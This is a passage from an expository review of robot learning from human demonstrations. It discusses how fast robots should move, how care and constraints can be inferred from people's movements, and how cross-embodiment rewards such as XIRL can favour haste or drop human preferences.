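The tasks and robots differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the methods. When Oh and colleagues tried Hu and colleagues' method on two tasks of their own, it succeeded in 27 of 40 trials but was no faster overall than the original timing. Still, in all four rows, the robot moved much faster than its demonstrations without succeeding less often. Much of the slowness in those demonstrations was evidently unnecessary for the tasks.

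Some parts of a task need a slower pace than others. Yang and colleagues had a robot fold shirts at one, two and three times its original speed, with a person stepping in whenever it ran into trouble. The person had to step in much more often at higher speeds, but mostly while the robot was folding the sleeves. The researchers explain that this stage needs high precision and a specific speed to stop the fabric from slipping. Most of the task tolerated a higher speed, so slowing all of it down for the sleeves would waste time.

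Human operators used a throttle to find the right speed for each stage. They sped the robot up when all was going well and slowed it down when they expected a failure. Each day's choices trained a model that set the starting speed for the next day. On three tasks, including shirt folding, the robot came close to the speed of a person working comfortably in the same style.

All these studies measure success and time, so they can show what a task requires but not what people want. If a robot slows down beside a person and this doesn't affect whether it succeeds, an optimiser will remove the slowness. Hu and colleagues' rule might even favour removing it, because a slow, smooth movement is easy to predict. A learned reward for progress can also encourage haste, since a robot that finishes early may collect more reward. Yang and colleagues encouraged their operators to beat a daily target time,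 so the throttle recorded how fast the robot could safely go, not how fast anyone wanted it to go. If someone sitting next to the robot controlled the throttle, it could record their preference.

### How fast people want robots to move

Studies of people's preferences around robots show that speed matters. In *CALM* (2026), participants stopped a robot as it approached them, and 35 of the 41 said its speed affected when they stopped it. Distance was the only factor mentioned by more people (39), while 29 mentioned the sound it made. The position of the robot's arm also had a large effect on their comfort.

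People generally want faster robots to stay farther away. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reviews studies in which pedestrians felt less comfortable and preferred more room as a robot's speed increased. A study of 30 people listed in *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) found a similar pattern at speeds between 0.25 and 0.75 metres per second. For industrial arms, *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) reports that low speeds and larger distances make people feel safer, but the best speed depends on the robot's size and the person's experience with robots.

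Slower robot movement is not always better. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a factory robot that either slowed down or sped up while moving to avoid a person. Participants found it more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough when it slowed down, although the differences were small. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), each participant did about 40 handovers with a robot and adjusted how it handed them objects. Participants tended to choose speeds above the middle of the available range, even if they had no experience with robots.

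These preferences are hard to express as one speed for all bodies. People may well want time to react to anything that approaches them, but how much time they need depends on its size, its distance and how well they know it. A video of a person handing over a cup shows what speed suited the recipient when the arm was human and familiar, but not what speed they would accept from a large metal arm.

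In *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), a feeding robot took about 9 seconds to bring a fork to someone's mouth, roughly five times as long as the 1.8 seconds a person takes. The robot could have moved faster, but the researchers chose its speed using an earlier study of what people with limited mobility prefer from a robot.

The researchers then applied the same ratio to the timing of bites. They multiplied the figure for people eating together, 9.9 seconds, by 5 to keep the phases in proportion, then subtracted 5 seconds for the robot's own movement, which gave 44.5 seconds. This repeats the mistake of the stretched pour, because people don't chew or talk five times more slowly when a robot holds the fork.

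Users of the same robot can also disagree about its pace. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that took about 40 seconds per mouthful. Participants without disabilities were neutral about whether that was fast enough, while those with motor impairments were satisfied on average. One of them, an expert user named Henry Evans, wanted it to go faster. The researchers suggest letting each user adjust the speed.

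## Caution

People slow down to be careful as well as to be accurate. They also keep their distance from breakable things and avoid some movements altogether. Someone may carry a full glass slowly because the contents spill easily or the glass is fragile or precious, because their hand is unsteady, or because somebody watching would worry if the glass moved faster.

A person handling a glass near onlookers takes care for the sake of the glass and the onlookers, and also allows for an unsteady hand. Only the unsteady hand belongs to the person's body. A robot that takes over the task should be as careful with the glass and consider the same onlookers, but it should allow for its own errors instead of an unsteady hand.

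### Recognising care in people

*Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software can recognise care from movement alone. Fifteen people moved four identical plastic glasses between a scale on a table and two shelves. Two glasses weighed 167 g and two weighed 667 g, with coins and screws making up the weight. At each weight, one glass was full to the brim with water and the other had none.

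The software received the hand's speed and angular velocity, and the curvature and radius of curvature of its path. These measurements came from markers on the hand or from the low-resolution camera of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The researchers trained each classifier on all but one person, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for each person. The ranges below cover two classifier designs, and guessing would score 50%.

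| What the classifier had to tell apart | Markers on the hand | Robot's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Full of water or no water | 92–95% | 88–91% |
| Light or heavy | 55–62% | 53–54% |

The figures for water leave out one volunteer, who moved even the glasses without water carefully. This person's movements with those glasses took a median of 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.47 for the others. Using the hand markers, one classifier classified only 52% of this person's movements correctly. It may well have recognised the person's care correctly and been wrong only about whether the glass held water. A robot that learned from this volunteer would be careful with glasses that don't need it.

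Care can also be hard to see even when an object needs it. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021), iCub classified the movements of 11 new people as they happened, using only speed. When people had to steer the glasses around columns, it recognised 75% of the careful movements and was right 81.3% of the time overall. It recognised only 38% of the careful movements at the shelves and 2.5% on an open table, where people moved the glasses about 40 cm.

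On the open table, people did not take significantly longer with the full glasses than with the others. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that people either took no particular care there or showed it in another way, such as where they looked. In either case, a robot that learned from their speed would not learn caution, although a brim-full glass can still spill there.

### How far to stay from a vase

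Suppose a person carrying a tray passes 6 cm from a vase. The person's hand strays from its intended path with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so 6 cm is three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the tray touches the vase about once in 740 passes. A robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm has the same risk at 1.5 cm.

But the vase's owner may want 6 cm for peace of mind, in which case the robot should keep 6 cm too. A film of one person passing the vase fits both explanations. A film of a steadier person would help to choose between them:

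| Who passes the vase | Positional error | Distance for equal risk | Distance if the owner also wants at least 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the film | 2 cm | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| A steadier person | 1 cm | 3 cm | 6 cm |
| A precise robot | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 6 cm |
| An imprecise robot | 3 cm | 9 cm | 9 cm |

The owner's wish sets a minimum, so the imprecise robot still has to keep a distance of 9 cm. The owner may also want more distance from a robot than from a friend.

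The calculation assumes that a touch does the same damage whoever causes it. Suppose instead that a person who touches the vase feels it and draws back, so only one touch in ten knocks it over, while the robot knocks it over every time. To be equally safe, the robot has to touch it a tenth as often. It can do this by staying only slightly farther away, at about 3.6 standard deviations, or 1.8 cm.

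A constant error matters much more. If a misaligned camera makes the robot pass 1 cm closer to the vase than planned, a margin of 1.5 cm shrinks to 0.5 cm. That is one standard deviation, so the robot touches the vase on about 16% of passes. A robot that repeats its movements precisely can therefore still need a wide margin if nobody has checked it for constant error.

### Robots that look careful

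Robots can reassure people by moving in a visibly careful way. *Property-Aware Robot Object Manipulation* (2021) describes a model that learns from recordings of people carrying glasses and generates new speed patterns, either careful or not. The careful ones have a lower top speed and a longer deceleration. According to *Robots with Different Embodiments Can Express and Influence Carefulness in Object Manipulation* (2022), observers could recognise care in the movements of both iCub and Baxter, which have very different bodies.

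In *If You Are Careful, So Am I!* (Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues, 2023), 12 people took plastic cups from a Kinova robot arm, which does not look human, and judged from its movement whether each cup was meant to be full or empty. They were right in 189 of 240 trials, and in most of their mistakes they saw care where none was intended. They took 0.44 seconds longer to reach for the cup after a careful movement, even when they had misjudged the movement. All the cups were empty, because the researchers considered it dangerous for a robot to carry water.

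The same group later had the arm carry water. In *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues, 2023), 15 people handed it cups, either empty or nearly full. In one condition, the arm moved full cups with a careful, human-like speed pattern and empty cups more briskly. In the other, it moved every cup at one constant speed, faster than the careful pattern. It spilled nothing in either condition, so this robot did not need to move as slowly as the careful pattern to avoid spilling.

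It is less clear whether people wanted the extra slowness. They expressed no strong preference between the conditions, but they had handed over the cups themselves and knew what was in them, so they learned nothing new from the robot's movement. They spent less of their own time on each set of four cups when the robot adapted its speed (44.4 seconds, compared with 49.5), but this may be because the robot handled empty cups faster rather than because it handled full ones more slowly.

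People may also move carefully in part to inform others. Even before touching the cups, the participants reached more slowly for full ones than for empty ones. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that working with a partner may be one reason, though they did not test this. If so, a film of someone working with a partner may show more care than the object needs.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

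Someone who never carries a cup over a laptop may be following a rule. Roboticists call such a rule a *constraint*, and *inverse constraint learning* tries to infer it from demonstrations. The basic method, used in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), is to look for better ways of doing the task that the demonstrator didn't use. If the demonstrator could have saved effort by crossing a region but didn't, the region may be off limits.

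*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into a calculation. The method starts with a known reward, such as a preference for short paths, and the usual exponential rule for how people choose, then looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely.

Suppose a person can move a cup over a laptop, in front of it or behind it, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3 respectively. Without any constraint, the person should go over the laptop 67% of the time. If ten films show the person going only in front or behind, assuming a ban on going over makes each film about three times as likely, and all ten together more than 50,000 times as likely. The method rejects a ban on going behind because some of the films show the person doing so.

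If the method could choose any constraint, it would forbid everything the person did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the match too little. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes another safeguard, looking for one constraint that explains behaviour across several tasks.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 people walking around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three patches of clear floor as forbidden. A stricter stopping rule might have removed these patches, at the risk of missing more of the obstacle.

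More basically, the method can't distinguish a prohibition from an inability. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A driver with a more powerful car should still obey the speed limit but can accelerate faster.

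In the cup example, the person may avoid the space above the laptop because of a stiff shoulder. The ten films and the inferred ban would be the same. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) proposes using this kind of inference to find people's joint limits from their movements. The calculation can be used to find either kind of limit, but the result doesn't show which kind it is.

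### Margins that depend on the demonstrator

Even when a prohibition is real, the method may infer one that is too broad. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, in the ideal case, the method recovers both the states that count as failure, such as touching the vase, and every state from which this particular demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. Safe demonstrations never enter either kind of state, so they can't show where the real prohibition begins.

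Suppose a person's hand moves towards a vase at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 6.25 cm to stop, so a careful person moving at that speed never gets closer than that. A robot that can brake at 5 m/s² needs only 2.5 cm, so it stays farther away than necessary if it copies the person's distance. A robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm, so it hits the vase if it copies that distance. If it instead adds its own stopping distance to the person's 6.25 cm, it keeps 18.75 cm away, which is more than it needs.

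Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with a simulated vehicle steering around a round obstacle. They learned constraints from two versions of the vehicle, one of which could turn and change speed more quickly. The less agile version produced a larger forbidden region around the same obstacle. They conclude that a constraint learned from an agile demonstrator transfers well, because it nearly matches the real obstacle and each new body can add its own margin.

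This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020), which reports that learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies. Qadri and colleagues point out that research on constraint learning often uses agile agents, for which the two kinds of region are almost the same.

One suggestion is to learn a constraint from each of several bodies and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would remove any margin that only some of the bodies need. If all the demonstrators are human, however, a margin that every human arm needs would remain.

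### Inferring what the demonstrator can do

A robot would make fewer of these mistakes if it knew what the demonstrator was capable of. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, try to infer this from movement. In their simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one of them has a hidden limit, such as a joint that can't turn beyond a certain angle. A third robot watches, then replaces the unrestricted one in a new task with obstacles.

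The watching robot considers a list of possible limits, 172 in one setting, and estimates how well each would explain both robots' actions. The unrestricted robot's actions are useful evidence because it compensates for its partner. With two arms on fixed bases, including those actions roughly halved the error in the inferred limits.

The table shows how often the third robot and its restricted partner completed the new tasks, after the third robot had watched eight demonstrations.

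| Setting | Robot ignores the limit | Robot infers the limit | Robot knows the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 51.9% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Two arms on fixed bases | 0% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 25.9% | 63.0% | 70.4% |

Applying this to people would be harder. The watching robot knew the goal, the physics and how the other robots chose their actions, and it considered only physical limits as explanations for the restricted robot's behaviour. If that robot had been obeying a rule, such as never passing over a laptop, the method would have treated the rule as an inability. Constraint learning can do the reverse and treat an inability as a rule, so a robot that watches people needs to consider both explanations.

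Ye and colleagues rely on the fact that a physical limit stays with the robot when the task changes. A rule about a laptop applies no matter who is carrying the cup. A robot can look for this difference when it watches a person. For example, if someone keeps a cup away from a laptop but reaches over the laptop to switch on a lamp, a stiff shoulder can't be the reason.

Such comparisons can still mislead. *Conjugated Capabilities* (2025), which deals with testing factory workers' abilities, warns that poor eyesight can look like poor reach.

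Asking people to compare demonstrations can reveal constraints as well as preferences. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a way to infer constraints from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations. If those groups included movements by the robot, people could reject movements that their own bodies could never make.

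### Dangers that demonstrations don't show

Constraint learning can find only rules against things the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to do. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, their method missed a ban on a diagonal move because the agent had little reason to make that move anyway. For the same reason, constraint learning can't find many of the rules a robot needs. A person holding a child's hand never shows that squeezing with the force of an industrial gripper is forbidden, because the person can't squeeze that hard.

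The softness of the human body also makes some movements safe that would be dangerous for a rigid robot. Someone reaching into a crowded cupboard may brush against several glasses without harming them. If an arm with effective mass *m* moving at speed *v* hits a glass that can't move away, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force is *v*√(*km*). A hand with an effective mass of 1 kg and a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, moving at 0.2 m/s, presses on the glass with a peak force of about 9 N. At the same speed, a rigid arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 50,000 N/m presses with about 89 N.

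These masses and stiffnesses are only illustrative, but a robot could copy the path and speed exactly and still break the glass. The arm would have to slow to 0.02 m/s to keep the force at 9 N. Padding as soft as the hand would reduce the force to 18 N at the original speed, but a designer watching a film of the person would see no reason for either precaution.

People also rely on touch to stop before they do damage. Someone who pulls a jammed drawer feels it resist and lets go. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that joint sensors measure how an arm moves, while force or touch sensors can detect resistance or slip. It adds that trial and error is useful only when the body can tolerate the trial. A robot without force sensing may therefore need a rule about jammed drawers that a person doesn't need.

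Some human caution is unnecessary for a robot, but dropping it can create a new danger. A heat-resistant gripper can pick up a hot pan without damage, but it may stay hot afterwards and burn the next person it touches. A person filmed doing the same task doesn't have to guard against this, because a human hand doesn't get hot enough to burn someone else.

People therefore can't label the safe ways to handle an object once and use those labels for every body. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about where to grasp. Some places that people had correctly marked as ones a human hand could wrap around were too wide for one gripper but fit another.

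Robot designers can work out the dangers for each body. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes software that does this for caregiving robots by generating constraints that suit both the robot and its surroundings. One constraint is not to block the user's view during feeding, which is harder for the bulky Franka arm. A person's slimmer forearm may stay out of the way without effort, so a film of one person feeding another may not show that the view matters.

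Knowing the constraints does not guarantee that a robot can satisfy them. One arm, the Kinova Gen3, succeeded about 87% of the time and satisfied its constraints about 90% of the time. Two arms with a more restricted range of movement succeeded about 75% of the time and satisfied their constraints about 55% of the time. If such an arm can't satisfy an important constraint, it may have to leave the task to a person, even if people do that task without visible caution.

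## Rewards that measure progress across bodies

In robotics, a *progress reward* scores only how close a scene is to the finished task, so it should suit any body that can finish it. With the pens, for example, the score rises as they go into the cup, however they get there. Nobody has to work out which parts of the person's manner are artifacts, because the reward doesn't measure manner. But it also leaves out the person's preferences, unless they affect how finished the scene looks.

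XIRL is the standard example of a progress reward learned from several bodies. More recent ones include *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from the time between frames, and general-purpose models such as Robometer, which *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) cites.

### How XIRL learns a reward

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) starts with videos of different bodies successfully doing the same task. A neural network φ, the encoder, turns each frame into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Training aims to give frames from the same stage of the task similar embeddings, whichever body they show.

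Nobody labels the stages. The encoder learns them through *temporal cycle-consistency*, a method that Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Pick frame number *t* from one video, with embedding *u*.
2. Find its *soft nearest neighbour* in another video. This is a weighted average of all the embeddings there, in which an embedding v has a weight proportional to e^(−‖u − v‖²), so the closest ones count most.
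3. Cycle back by comparing this average with every frame of the first video. The same kind of weighting gives an average frame number, μ.
4. Calculate the loss, (μ − t)², and adjust the encoder to reduce it.

Suppose a video of a person has three frames, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and a video of a slower robot has five, with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The person's second frame has a soft nearest neighbour of 2 in the robot's video, which leads back to the second frame, so the loss is zero. If the encoder instead responds only to the presence of a gripper and gives all five robot frames the embedding 2, every frame of the person's video leads back to the second one, and the loss is 1 for the first and third frames. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to respond to something that changes in the same order in both videos, such as how many pens are in the cup.

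After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and average the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos. This average, *g*, represents the finished task. The reward for a scene *s* is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is a scaling constant, set to the average distance from *g* at the start of the videos. The reward is zero when the scene matches the goal and negative otherwise. A new robot then trains on this reward.

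### Tests on other bodies

To test the method, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three blocks into a target zone. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations by each of four bodies. The bodies differ in how many blocks they can move at once (*Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization*, 2022).

| Body | Blocks moved at once | Average length of a demonstration |
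|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 3 | 48.0 steps |
| Medium stick | 2 | 59.9 steps |
| Short stick | 1 | 81.7 steps |
| Gripper | 1 | 110.8 steps |

In each of four experiments, the researchers learned a reward from three bodies and used it to train a fourth. The fourth body learned the task considerably faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards they tried. One of those matched frames by elapsed time, which assumes that every body works at the same rate. Training with XIRL's reward was also at least as efficient as training with the true reward, which counts only the blocks in the zone and so gives no guidance until one arrives. A later method, from *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022), achieved comparable results in this setting.

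These experiments show that a reward can transfer a task to a different body without transferring the demonstrators' strategies. They can't show whether it also transfers preferences about manner, because the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, and no one had a preference about how the blocks reached the zone.

Another test used 198 videos of a real person pushing a puck, 806 seconds in total, from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020). XIRL learned a reward from these videos alone, and a simulated Sawyer arm trained with that reward learned to push the puck. The arm needed less practice than with the earlier paper's own method, which requires people to pair human frames with robot frames. Zakka and colleagues did not train a real robot.

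Zakka and colleagues also applied XIRL's learned reward to a recording of a robot arm colliding with a drawer instead of opening it. The task's own reward stayed at zero, but XIRL's rose as the arm approached the drawer. They consider this an advantage, since partial credit helps a robot learn early in training. The result is less encouraging for manner, because the arm earned credit for an approach that ended in a collision.

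### Why progress rewards favour haste

Dwibedi and colleagues list the speed of an event among the differences that alignment should ignore. Their examples include videos of people pouring drinks, in which quick and slow pours go through the same stages. XIRL's encoder also processes only one still image at a time, so it can't encode how fast anything is moving.

The reward for a single scene therefore doesn't depend on speed, but the total reward for a whole movement does. Suppose κ = 1 and a robot has five steps in which to lower a glass onto a table:

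| Movement | Squared distance from the goal at each step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | −6 |
| Gentle | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −10 |

Both movements end with the glass on the table, but the quick one scores higher because the glass spends more time at the goal. Even if everyone in the videos lowered the glass gently, the ranking would be the same. A designer who wanted the gentle movement would have to penalize the quick one by more than 4.

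The preference for haste comes partly from how the reward adds up. If the robot instead earned the reduction in squared distance at each step, the quick movement would earn 2 + 2 and the gentle one 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, so they would tie. But most robots learn with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the quick movement earns 3.8 and the gentle one 3.44, so this reward still favors haste, but by less than the original reward did.

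A detour can disappear for the same reason. If everyone in the videos carries a cup around a laptop, the training data never shows a cup above the laptop, so the encoder's embedding of that scene is unreliable. If the embedding places the cup halfway to its destination, the robot gets a higher reward for moving it straight over the laptop. The robot would keep the detour only if the unfamiliar scene happened to get an embedding far from the goal. Experiments with users have since found that progress rewards can give high scores to behaviour people dislike.

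### Pooling bodies as a filter

When an encoder is trained on several bodies at once, it tends to respond to changes that all the bodies share, which make frames easier to match, and not to differences in how the bodies look, which make matching harder. This training removes much of what is peculiar to one body, but it doesn't select for what people want.

Suppose the videos show a hand and a gripper lowering pens into a glass, and a scoop that can only tip them in. The owner of the glass would prefer the pens lowered. Because the videos don't all show lowering, the encoder is unlikely to learn to respond to it. A new robot with a gripper could lower the pens, but it would get no extra reward for doing so.

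The encoder can lose even a feature that all the bodies share if that feature never changes. If a cup stays level throughout every video, its tilt doesn't help identify which stage a frame comes from, so an encoder that ignores tilt cycles back just as well.

| What the videos show | Same for all bodies? | Changes with the stage? | Does it help to match frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens collecting in the cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
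| Fingers closing around a pen | No | Yes | Little |
| Pens lowered, by bodies that can | No | Yes | Little |
| A cup kept level throughout | Yes | No | No |
| A human forearm reaching and withdrawing, in every video | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the filter's other weakness. It keeps habits that come from anatomy all the demonstrators share. Zakka and colleagues also recorded X-REAL, a real-world dataset of 93 videos in which people move five pens into one cup and then into another. They held the pens in nine ways, from a bare hand, which took 10.8 seconds on average, to quick-grip clamps, which took 38.1. The others include tweezers, kitchen tongs, ski gloves and costume lobster claws. Pooling the videos should make the encoder less sensitive to fingers. But a human arm moved the pens in every video, so pooling can't remove habits that come from the shoulder or elbow.

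Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, tried XIRL without pooling, using demonstrations from only one body, either the gripper or the long stick, to train the other. They also gave XIRL a list of positions instead of images. Their own method first selected the parts of that list most closely tied to the demonstrator's progress, which were mainly the positions of the blocks rather than of the agent. Their method scored close to the maximum and consistently beat this version of XIRL. Selecting what to compare can therefore partly replace pooling, though the comparison did not test XIRL as designed, because it used positions instead of images.

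The same researchers then varied how much information about the demonstrator their method kept. They used two simulated runners, a one-legged "hopper" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", and each learned from demonstrations by the other. When the method kept only three numbers about the demonstrator's torso, both learners lay on the floor and pushed themselves along. With six or more numbers, they kept their torsos off the ground for longer and moved more like the demonstrator, but on average they covered less distance and learned less reliably.

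Keeping more information therefore preserved more of the demonstrator's manner, but Franzmeyer and colleagues had no way to keep the demonstrator's preferences without also keeping what came from its anatomy. They ask whether a humanoid imitating a cheetah should crawl like the cheetah or walk in the same direction. They call the problem under-defined because the demonstrations alone don't answer this.

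### When some demonstrations are bad

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when some videos don't. They added random actions to trained X-MAGICAL policies until they had equal numbers of recordings with zero, one, two and three blocks in the zone. They learned rewards from 200 recordings of each of three bodies and used those rewards to train the medium stick.

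XIRL taught the medium stick to push in all three blocks quickly and consistently when it used only successful recordings. With the mixed recordings, the stick didn't get any block near the zone, even though the researchers calculated *g* from examples of the finished task. They suggest this happened because cycling back matches the end of a failed attempt with the end of a successful one. The learned reward did rise towards the end of one failed recording.

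They then tried three ways of adding human judgement, two of which recovered much of the lost performance. *X-RLHF* drops cycle-consistency and learns a reward from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of recordings. *XIRL-Buckets* sorts the recordings into 18 groups by quality and matches frames only within a group, which takes about 600 ratings. *XTriplets* learns from rankings of three recordings at a time and performed about as badly as a reward that only recognises finished scenes.

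| Reward | Pairs of recordings ranked correctly | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful recordings only | 84% | Best of the four |
| XIRL, mixed recordings | 75% | Gets no block near the zone |
| X-RLHF | 85% | Well below the best |
| XIRL-Buckets | 71% | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |

XIRL-Buckets ranked recordings less accurately than XIRL did with mixed data, yet it trained a far better policy. So a reward can evidently rank finished recordings well and still mislead a robot trained to maximise it.

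The study simulated human judgement with a program that preferred whichever recording had the higher average reward per step, based on the share of blocks in the zone at that moment. Recordings in which the blocks arrived early had higher averages, so these preferences also favoured speed. The policies trained with X-RLHF became greedy, pushing as many blocks as possible into the zone at once and gaining little from going back for the rest.

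Careless successes may be harder to deal with than failures. Whether someone drops pens into a cup or lowers them in, the recording ends in much the same scene, so matching frames by stage treats the two as equivalent. Sorting recordings by carefulness instead of by blocks delivered could separate careless successes from careful ones, but Mattson and colleagues did not try this.

### Splitting "what" from "how"

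In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) separate what a robot should accomplish from how it should do so. They argue that videos of many different bodies can teach the "what", and that only the "how" depends on the specific robot.

The reward model takes a written instruction and a video of the attempt so far, and scores how well they match. Training raises the scores of correctly paired videos and captions and lowers the scores of mismatched ones. It also penalizes any drop in the score during a successful video, so the model learns to give higher scores as the attempt progresses.

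The researchers trained the model on 698,000 captioned recordings of various real robots, then used it to help a simulated Sawyer arm learn 25 tasks. When rewarded only for finishing a task, the arm succeeded 58% of the time after a fixed amount of practice. With the model's score added to the reward, it succeeded 63% of the time, but the difference could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 4 points. On tasks the arm could learn with or without the score, it needed about half as much practice with it.

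The model reduces each video to 12 evenly spaced frames, so a 6-second movement and the same movement at half the speed produce nearly the same 12 pictures. An instruction to lower a glass slowly would be of little use, because the model couldn't detect whether the robot had moved slowly. Alakuijala and colleagues count faster execution as one way a robot can improve on its demonstrations.

The split between "what" and "how" leaves no obvious place for preferences about manner. A preference that a robot go around a laptop concerns how it does the task, but doesn't depend on the robot's body. If the instruction says "around the laptop", the preference becomes part of the "what" and the model could in principle learn to check it, but otherwise the robot is free to ignore it.

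### Rewards for looking like the demonstrator

Another kind of reward scores how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the videos at each step, rather than how near it is to the end. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) train a model on videos of experts to predict each frame from the previous ones. The robot's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened next, plus a bonus for exploring.

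This can reverse the ranking of the two ways of lowering a glass. Suppose the videos show only gentle movements, so the model gives a gentle step a probability of 0.8, a quick step 0.05, and a step where the glass stays still on the table 0.8. The gentle movement takes four steps and scores 4 × ln 0.8 = −0.9. The quick one takes two steps, then rests for two, and scores 2 × ln 0.05 + 2 × ln 0.8 = −6.4.

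But the model learns to predict everything in the picture. If everyone in the videos has a bent elbow, a straight one is improbable and lowers the reward, just as a quick movement does. In the expert videos of Pong that Escontrela and colleagues used, the opponent's score was always zero, and the trained player became erratic once the opponent scored. Hiding the scoreboard made the player more stable.

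Rewarding likelihood can also encourage a robot to do nothing. In simulated robot-arm tasks, consecutive frames of the expert videos were so alike that the model gave high probabilities to a motionless arm, and the trained arms rarely moved. The researchers solved this by using only every fourth frame. The frame rate can therefore affect the pace that the reward encourages.

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to learners that look different from the expert. Its method, XIPER, redraws each picture of the learner to look like the expert, then calculates how probable the redrawn picture is, given the 16 before it. The redrawing software learns from random movements by both the learner and the expert, so nobody has to pair up their frames.

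The researchers tested XIPER on 11 simulated tasks. In eight, the learner was grey and the expert was orange. In the other three, the learner had a thicker body than the expert. XIPER did better than the alternatives on most tasks. The original method, which lacks the redrawing step, handled the change of colour reasonably well but did very badly when the body was thicker. In recordings of a real robot arm, the rewards tracked the arm's true progress, but the researchers did not train the arm, and none of the expert videos showed people.

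XIPER restores the visible manner that a progress reward discards, but it doesn't separate manner that reflects preference from manner that reflects anatomy. Redrawing can remove differences in how a body looks, such as a thick pole or the cables on a real arm, but the reward still reflects the expert's way of moving. If a person in the videos scoops up five pens, a gripper that carries one pen at a time still looks improbable after the software has redrawn it as a hand, so the reward would discourage the only strategy the gripper has. The reward might also penalize elbow positions that differ from a human's, depending on how the software redraws the arm. Tests with thicker bodies can't show whether it would.

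Rewarding only object motion is a compromise. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a reward that uses human video to predict how points on an object should move at each step. With 10 demonstrations and an hour of practice, a real robot improved at its task, and the method clearly outperformed rewards based on the time remaining until the goal. For the coffee cup, this reward would probably preserve the detour but not the grip force, as Kallakuri's recordings of object motion do.

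### Alignment without a reward

*BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) uses cycle-consistency to train a policy without learning a reward. It pairs recordings of people wearing camera glasses with recordings of a teleoperated robot doing the same task. The goal is for the robot to cope with objects and scenes that appear only in the human recordings.

The paper's version of cycling back allows a frame to have several possible matches, because one task repeats the same pick-and-place cycle six or seven times per recording. It also gives less weight to frames that have no counterpart. A second step, dynamic time warping, finds the stretch of human video that best fits a stretch of robot video, speeding up or slowing down parts of it as needed. People worked about twice as fast as the robot on the repeated task and 3.4 times as fast when placing a cup on a saucer. In unfamiliar scenes, time warping raised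 the share of matched frames that were in the same phase of the repeated task from 24.7% to 57.8%.

In new settings, the robot then performed 45% better, averaged over the two tasks, than with joint training on human and robot data alone, and 138% better than with robot data alone. Pairing the recordings at random made performance worse, so the alignment itself was useful.

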